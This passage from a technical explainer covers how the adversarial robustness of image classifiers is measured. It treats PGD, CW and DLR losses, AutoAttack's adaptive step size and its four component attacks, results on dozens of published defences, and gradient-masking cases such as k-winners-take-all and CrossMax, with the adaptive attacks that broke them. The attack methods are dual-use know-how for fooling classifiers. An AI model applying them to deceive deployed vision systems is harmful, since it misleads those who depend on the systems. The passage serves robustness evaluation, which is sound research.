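The warning signs were much weaker for the bilateral model. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 3.0 points lower under CW100 than under CE100. Increasing the cross-entropy attack from 20 to 100 steps lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, compared with 0.4 for Mądry's network. Both differences are unusual for adversarial training, but neither looks alarming next to a lead of more than 12 points over Mądry's network, and the 1,000-step test seemed to confirm the model's robustness.

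Some results outside the main columns were also odd. The network trained with a budget of 4 appeared more robust at a budget of 8 than the one trained with a budget of 8, although it had never trained on images that far from the original. On SVHN, the accuracy of the version with the shorter training schedule fell from 54.4% under CE20 to 47.2% under CE100. On CIFAR-100, the best bilateral model beat Mądry's under CE100, 25.3% to 23.4%, but lost under CW100, 22.1% to 24.5%. Wang and Zhang described the CIFAR-100 results as comparable and suggested that the dataset has too few images per class.

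The gap between losses is in any case a poor guide to how far the lower column is from the truth. The table uses the tests by Croce and Hein with 100 steps of size 2, or the nearest equivalent for a budget of 0.031, and adds two networks from the same study by Ding and colleagues and by Kim and Wang:

| Network | CE100 minus CW100 | Lower column minus AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry | −1.0 | 0.8 |
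| Ding and colleagues | −1.1 | 8.9 |
| Kim and Wang | 2.3 | 21.7 |
| Bilateral, R-MC-LA-4 | 3.2 | 38.9 |
| Feature scattering | 11.5 | 18.7 |
| Pang and colleagues, adversarially trained | 11.6 | 0.9 |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 38.7 | 0.1 |

Feature scattering and Pang's network have almost the same gap between cross-entropy and CW, yet CW100 is nearly exact for Pang's network and almost 19 points too high for feature scattering. The network with the largest gap has the most accurate CW column. A large gap means that cross-entropy is failing and CW is doing better, but not necessarily that CW is doing well. When both attacks fail for the same reason, the gap can be small, as it is for the bilateral model.

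Changing the step size would have been more informative than adding another 900 steps, and would have taken less computation. CW100 needs the same computation with a step of 16 as with a step of 2, and a large gain from such a coarse step is hard to explain if the gradients are reliable. But even with a step of 16, CW100 left the bilateral network with 56.71% accuracy, more than twice what AutoAttack left.

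## AutoAttack on about fifty defences, and what papers report now

AutoAttack's results on the bilateral and feature scattering networks came from a larger study in which Croce and Hein ran the same attacks, with the same number of steps, on dozens of published defences. Their tables therefore show how much changing the loss or step size usually matters.

### The same attacks on 43 networks

Croce and Hein gathered 49 deterministic models from recent defence papers, 43 trained for an ℓ∞ budget and 6 for an ℓ2 budget. They used the original networks for most of these and retrained a few with the released code. The ℓ∞ group has 31 networks for CIFAR-10, 9 for MNIST, 2 for CIFAR-100 and 1 for ImageNet.

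They ran seven versions of PGD. Six used a fixed step size of a tenth, a quarter or twice the perturbation budget, each with and without momentum. The seventh, Auto-PGD (APGD), sets its own step size. They ran each version with three losses: cross-entropy, CW and the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which they introduced. Each of the resulting 21 attacks took 100 steps from each of five starting points, for up to 10,500 gradient steps per image, 525 times as many as CE20.

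Among the fixed-step attacks, momentum with a quarter of the budget most often gave the lowest accuracy. The table compares it with APGD, averaged over the 43 ℓ∞ networks:

| Loss | Momentum PGD, step ε/4 (%) | APGD (%) | Networks on which APGD beat all six fixed-step attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84 | 54.00 | 32 |
| CW | 50.42 | 49.46 | 37 |
| DLR | 50.47 | 48.53 | 35 |

Changing the loss from cross-entropy to CW lowers the average by 4.4 points at the fixed step size, while switching to the automatic step size lowers it by 0.8 to 1.9 points. These averages depend heavily on a few networks. The plain network of Pang and colleagues and the CIFAR-10 network of Atzmon and colleagues together account for 2.9 of the 4.4 points.

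Cross-entropy was the stronger loss on 17 of the 43 networks, but never by more than 1.3 points. On the other 26, CW's advantage ranged from almost nothing to 85 points. An evaluator who can run only one of the two therefore risks much less by choosing CW.

### A step size that adjusts itself

A large step lets an attack explore the budget, and a small one lets it settle on a peak. APGD starts with a step of twice the budget, or 16 levels at the usual budget of 8, and decides at certain checkpoints whether to halve it. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step if either of these conditions holds:

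- the loss rose on fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint;
- the step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the best loss so far has not improved since then.

For example, there are 19 steps between the first two checkpoints, so APGD halves the step size if the loss rose on 14 or fewer of them. It then continues from the image with the highest loss so far. If APGD halves the step size at each of the first four checkpoints, the step size is 1 from step 70 onwards.

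APGD also carries over part of its previous move. If $z^{k+1}$ is the image that an ordinary PGD step would produce, the next image is

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_S\big(x^k + 0.75\,(z^{k+1} - x^k) + 0.25\,(x^k - x^{k-1})\big).$$

The checkpoints are fixed fractions of the total number of steps, so a run of 1,000 steps keeps its first step size for 220 steps, compared with 22 in a run of 100. The user chooses only the number of steps. APGD did worse than fixed-step PGD mainly on networks, such as those trained with feature scattering, where a step of twice the budget works best throughout and halving it weakens the attack.

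### The difference of logits ratio

As a formula, the DLR loss is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here $\pi_1$ is the class with the highest logit and $\pi_3$ the class with the third highest. For logits of (4, 2, 1) with class 1 as the true class, the loss is $-(4-2)/(4-1)$, or −0.67. Adding 1,000 to every logit leaves both differences unchanged, and multiplying the logits by 100 turns the fraction into 200/300, which is still 2/3. Neither operation changes the classifier's decisions, so Croce and Hein wanted a loss that stays the same under both. The CW loss stays the same when a constant is added to every logit, but changes when the logits are rescaled.

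The denominator also changes the direction of the attack. In this example the coefficients on the three logits are −0.11, 0.33 and −0.22, so DLR pushes the third class down twice as hard as the true class. If the third logit were −10 instead of 1, the coefficients would be −0.061, 0.071 and −0.010, much closer to CW's pattern of (−1, 1, 0). DLR therefore differs most from CW when several wrong classes are close together.

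This is not always an advantage. On the network of Atzmon and colleagues, plain PGD with a step size of a quarter of the perturbation budget left 51.99% accuracy with the DLR loss and 40.28% with the CW loss. But when Croce and Hein compared the best result for each loss on each network, CW was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better.

The targeted version replaces the strongest rival with a chosen class $t$:

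$$\text{Targeted-DLR} = -\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{\pi_1} - (z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})/2}$$

With the old denominator, the gradient would be zero whenever the true class ranked first and the target third. The denominator would then equal the numerator, so the loss would be −1 whatever the logits were. The new denominator avoids this.

### The four attacks in AutoAttack

AutoAttack combines two versions of APGD with FAB and Square Attack. FAB searches for the smallest perturbation, using a linear approximation of the decision boundary at each step. Square Attack randomly changes square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help the attack.

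| Attack | Standard settings | Models with accuracy below the published figure, of 49 | Largest shortfall against the best of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | One untargeted run of 100 steps | 21 | 89 points |
| APGD, targeted DLR | Nine target classes, 100 steps each | 45 | Under 12 points |
| FAB, targeted | Nine target classes, 100 steps each | 39 | 59 points |
| Square Attack | One run of 5,000 queries | 17 | 70 points |

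Every attack in the table fails badly on some network, but on each network at least one of the four works well. Square Attack brought accuracy below the published figure on only 17 models, but these included all nine MNIST models.

Nine targets cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10. On datasets with more classes, AutoAttack uses the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. Outside MNIST, targeting made APGD with DLR stronger in 35 of 36 comparisons and FAB stronger in 29 of 32. Croce and Hein left the cross-entropy attack untargeted because that is its usual form and it worked best on defences that use randomness.

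The two APGD components take up to 1,000 forward and backward passes per image, compared with 200 for CE100 and CW100 together. FAB adds up to 900 steps, and Square Attack adds up to 5,000 forward passes. None of the settings needs tuning for a particular defence.

### Results on 49 models

Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the published figure for all but one of the 49 models. The median difference was 3.9 points, so the typical evaluation was moderately optimistic. About a quarter were badly wrong, with differences of more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for 8 of those. Some papers had used only part of the test set, so weak attacks may not explain the whole difference in every case.

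The exception was the network of Qin and colleagues. Their evaluation, with 180 restarts, had reduced its accuracy to 52.81%, while AutoAttack reduced it to 52.84%, a difference of three images in 10,000.

The ranking of the defences changed more than one would expect from the median. Seven CIFAR-10 networks had published robust accuracies above the 47.04% reported for Mądry's network at the same budget, but scored below its 44.04% under AutoAttack. One of them, by Zhang and Xu, fell from 68.7% to 36.45%.

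Croce and Hein also attacked nine models, from three papers, that classify images with some randomness. Such a model may give different answers to the same image, so a gradient computed on one run may be of little use on the next. Croce and Hein therefore averaged 20 gradients before each APGD step, a technique called Expectation over Transformation (EoT). All nine models had lower accuracy under AutoAttack than their papers reported, seven of them by more than 10 points. The accuracy of an adversarially trained version of the ME-Net defence fell from 52.8% to 26.3%.

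Cross-entropy was stronger than DLR on all nine. It suits this setting because it keeps lowering the true class's probability after the first error, and the model may still classify an image just across the decision boundary correctly on the next run.

### Why the ensemble includes an attack without gradients

Chang Xiao and colleagues proposed k-winners-take-all, an activation function that keeps the $k$ largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. With $k = 2$, a layer with values (5, 3, 2.99, 1) passes on (5, 3, 0, 0). If a tiny change to the image raises the third value to 3.01, the layer passes on (5, 0, 3.01, 0) instead. The network's output jumps, but the gradient at the original image doesn't reflect the jump because it is computed with the first two values kept and the others set to zero.

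The published accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 52.4%. Croce and Hein obtained these results:

| Attack on k-winners-take-all | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 79.28 |
| CE100, five restarts | 36.03 |
| CW100, five restarts | 35.53 |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 39.99 |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 32.34 |
| FAB, targeted | 79.28 |
| Square Attack | 20.44 |
| AutoAttack | 18.50 |

The CE and CW results are within half a point of each other and nearly twice as high as AutoAttack's. FAB broke no images. Square Attack did far better than any gradient attack because it tests each change by its effect on the output, so it still works when the output jumps.

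The 18.50% figure was still too high. Square Attack, with 10,000 queries and ten restarts, reduced accuracy to 8.0% on 500 images. RobustBench now lists 7.40% as the best known figure, obtained with more restarts of Square Attack and one restart of APGD.

### A standard test or a new attack for every defence

Croce and Hein argue that the field needs a test that works without expert tuning. The 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues had not been enough, since some papers that tried to follow them still published figures that were much too high. A fixed test also makes it easier to compare defences. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence, but don't call it the ultimate attack.

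Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini, Wieland Brendel and Aleksander Mądry made the opposing case in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). They broke thirteen recently published defences, most of which their own authors had already tested with some form of adaptive attack. They concluded that no automated procedure can replace an attack designed for the specific defence. Against k-winners-take-all, one of the thirteen, they reduced the accuracy of a different, adversarially trained network to 0.16%.

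A defence designer can always add a component that a fixed set of attacks doesn't handle, perhaps without meaning to. But the thirteen failures show that adaptive attacks can be weak too, especially when the person running them would prefer the defence to survive. Pang and colleagues attacked their own network adaptively and still overestimated its accuracy by 31 points. According to the RobustBench FAQ, adaptive evaluations also take a lot of time and can't be standardised.

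According to its README, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, RobustBench does not accept models that use randomness or run an optimisation loop while classifying, because standard attacks are unreliable on them. Croce and colleagues also welcome adaptive evaluations from third parties, especially where AutoAttack flags a possible overestimate of robustness.

The leaderboard therefore has separate columns for accuracy under AutoAttack, the best known accuracy, and warnings of unreliable results. Carlini's *Initial Query*, a test question for language models, contains an earlier version of the leaderboard, with warnings for the defences k-winners-take-all and Stable Neural ODE. The entry is "Unknown" for many older networks, including the bilateral one.

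Stable Neural ODE extends an existing robust network with a component that solves a differential equation. Its accuracy was 71.28% under AutoAttack, but fell to 64.20% when evaluators instead made adversarial images on the original network and transferred them. The original network's robust accuracy is 66.56%, so the added component appeared to improve robustness by nearly 5 points under AutoAttack but reduced it by more than 2 points under the transferred attack.

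A smaller error in AutoAttack's results would put the wrong network first on RobustBench if the leaderboard used AutoAttack alone. In April 2026, the CIFAR-10 leader at the usual budget was a network by Bartoldson and colleagues, trained with 300 million extra synthetic images, with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% under AutoAttack. The runner-up, MeanSparse, modifies that network after training and scores 75.28% under AutoAttack. An attack that replaces the added operation with a smooth approximation when computing gradients lowers this to 73.10%, the best known estimate. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists the network by Bartoldson and colleagues first.

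### A defence that withstood AutoAttack

In 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence called "ensemble everything everywhere", which needs no adversarial training. It gives the network noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and collects predictions from several of its layers. The CrossMax rule then combines these predictions so that no single layer can dominate.

CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores. It then subtracts each class's highest remaining score from all the scores for that class, and finally takes the $k$-th highest score for each class. With three layers, three classes and $k = 2$, it works like this:

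| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Layer B | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Layer C | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Average | 3 | 4.3 | 1 |
| CrossMax | 0 | −2 | −3 |

The average is highest for class 2 because of one extreme score from layer C, while CrossMax selects class 1, which scores highest in two of the three layers. Sorting can also make gradients misleading, as in k-winners-take-all, because a small change to the image may change which layer supplies the score.

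Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with the released code and repeated its AutoAttack evaluation. They then built a stronger attack in stages. The table gives mean accuracy over ten runs on 100 test images:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
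| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Plus transfer from a copy without CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Plus EoT | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| Plus more averaging, more steps and the CW loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Best of two adaptive attacks | 10.9 | 13.6 |

Plain PGD on cross-entropy, with only more steps, was stronger than AutoAttack on both datasets. Zhang and colleagues think the large number of steps helped it work despite the randomness. The biggest single improvement on CIFAR-10 came from making adversarial images on a copy of the defence that used an average instead of CrossMax, then testing them on the real defence. The last stage changed several settings together, so its 16-point gain on CIFAR-10 can't be credited to the CW loss alone.

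Sampling error can't explain a fall from about 62% to 11%, even with only a hundred images. The defence's randomness would have disqualified it from RobustBench, so the result doesn't contradict the case for standard tests on the models that RobustBench admits. It does show that the standard test can be unreliable outside those limits. Zhang and colleagues, who include Croce, Hein, Tramèr and Carlini, state that running AutoAttack alone is not sufficient.

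As further evidence of robustness, Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that large perturbations aimed at a class such as "cat" produced images with cat-like features, as they often do on robust models. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model can have interpretable gradients without being robust.

A direct test of the attack would have raised doubts much earlier. In this test, the evaluator retrains the network's last layer so that every input is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then checks how many the attack finds. The original evaluation code found only 60% of them.

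Adaptive attacks can also contain errors. The first version of the report on this defence had a bug that allowed perturbations ten times larger than the budget, and its authors had to correct the results. For the corrected PGD attack, they saved the altered images to disk and used a separate program to check them against the budget and the original defence.

### Columns in papers of 2025 and 2026

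AutoAttack is now the expected test for a new defence. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) calls this "an unwritten rule". *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives the usual reason, which is to avoid false robustness from gradient masking. Many papers still report results from the older attacks alongside it.

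*ExGrad* (2026), published in October, reports PGD-20 with a budget of 8 and a step size of 2, which are the settings of Wang and Zhang's CE20. It also reports the two APGD components and the complete AutoAttack. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) prints PGD-20, PGD-100 and a 30-step CW attack, and adds the per-image worst case over its simpler attacks. The table gives CIFAR-10 results for some of the baselines in these two papers:

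| Baseline | PGD-20 (%) | PGD-100 (%) | CW (%) | Worst case (%) | Targeted APGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ExGrad*, adversarial training, smaller network | 53.41 | – | – | – | 49.15 | 49.12 |
| *ExGrad*, adversarial training, larger network | 55.21 | – | – | – | 51.86 | 51.84 |
| *Activation Amplification*, FTA2C, first version | 52.70 | 51.07 | 52.22 | 49.73 | – | 48.10 |
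| *Activation Amplification*, FTA2C, second version | 54.38 | 52.15 | 52.36 | 50.95 | – | 50.17 |

PGD-20 overestimates accuracy by 3.4 to 4.6 points on all four networks. Since this error varies by more than a point, a half-point improvement under PGD-20 is weak evidence of greater robustness by itself. Taking the worst result for each image across the other attacks closes about half of the gap between the lowest accuracy under any one of them and the accuracy under AutoAttack.

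On the *ExGrad* baselines, targeted APGD alone comes within 0.03 points of the full ensemble. FAB and Square Attack therefore added at most a few errors on these networks, which explains why some evaluators leave parts out. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* omits FAB because FAB was much less effective on the models tested, and it uses only a quarter of the test images. Its accuracy figures are about half a point higher than RobustBench's. These shortcuts are reasonable for a comparison within one paper, but the results aren't directly comparable with the leaderboard.

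Many claimed improvements are no larger than that. *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* (2026) reports the highest PGD, CW and AutoAttack accuracy among the methods it compares. Its AutoAttack accuracy for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 is 52.46%, which is 0.44 percentage points above the next best method, or 44 images if the test used all 10,000 test images.

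### Newer and faster attacks

On ordinary robust networks, newer attacks have found very few errors that AutoAttack missed. According to RobustBench, MALT, a 2024 attack by Melamed and colleagues, lowered the accuracy of the benchmark's leading CIFAR-100 network from 42.67% to 42.66%, a difference of one image in 10,000. On a smaller network from the same paper, MALT lowered accuracy from 38.83% to 38.77%, a difference of six images.

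Speed offers more room for improvement. Gao and colleagues report that their minimum-margin attack gets comparable results in about 3% of AutoAttack's time.

*Auto-ART* (2026) describes a preliminary check that is about 30 times faster than a full evaluation. The check's score had a rank correlation of 0.82 with AutoAttack over ten models, so it may help to sort candidate models, but it doesn't measure accuracy. The paper's evidence also needs checking, because its reference table gives 64.58% for a network that RobustBench lists at 60.73%.

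### What the older columns still offer

PGD-20 remains useful during development, because a 4-point error hardly matters when checking whether robustness has suddenly fallen to zero. A researcher can run it after every few rounds of training, then run AutoAttack once at the end.

Readers can also use the older columns to compare results with papers from before 2020, whose networks are not always available for retesting. This works only if the budget, step size, restarts and loss match and the networks do not mask gradients. If the weights are available, running AutoAttack on the old network is better.

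The main scientific use of CE20, CE100 and CW100 is diagnosis, because a single AutoAttack figure doesn't show which loss or step count fails on a network. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) tested classifiers that read marks on voting ballots and found that iterative cross-entropy attacks failed on ResNet-20, a small network. With a budget of 255, the attacker may replace the image with any other, so accuracy should fall to zero. One such attack left accuracy at 16%, so it was failing. The researchers then worked on a better version of APGD.

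Papers that find no masking use the same columns as supporting evidence. *MemLoss* (2025) reports accuracy under AutoAttack, 40-step PGD with five restarts, and 40 steps on the CW loss. It also reports 52.10% accuracy after both 500 and 1,000 PGD steps, and a drop from 51.86% to 51.82% when the number of restarts rises from 10 to 20. These results rule out an attack that only needed more steps or restarts, but not the kind of failure seen on the bilateral network, which passed a similar test.

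Comparing gradient attacks with a gradient-free attack is a better check for that. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) found the gradient-free Square Attack weaker than AutoAttack on its own defence, as it should be when gradients are useful. On two earlier defences, one of them Stable Neural ODE, a gradient-free attack was stronger.
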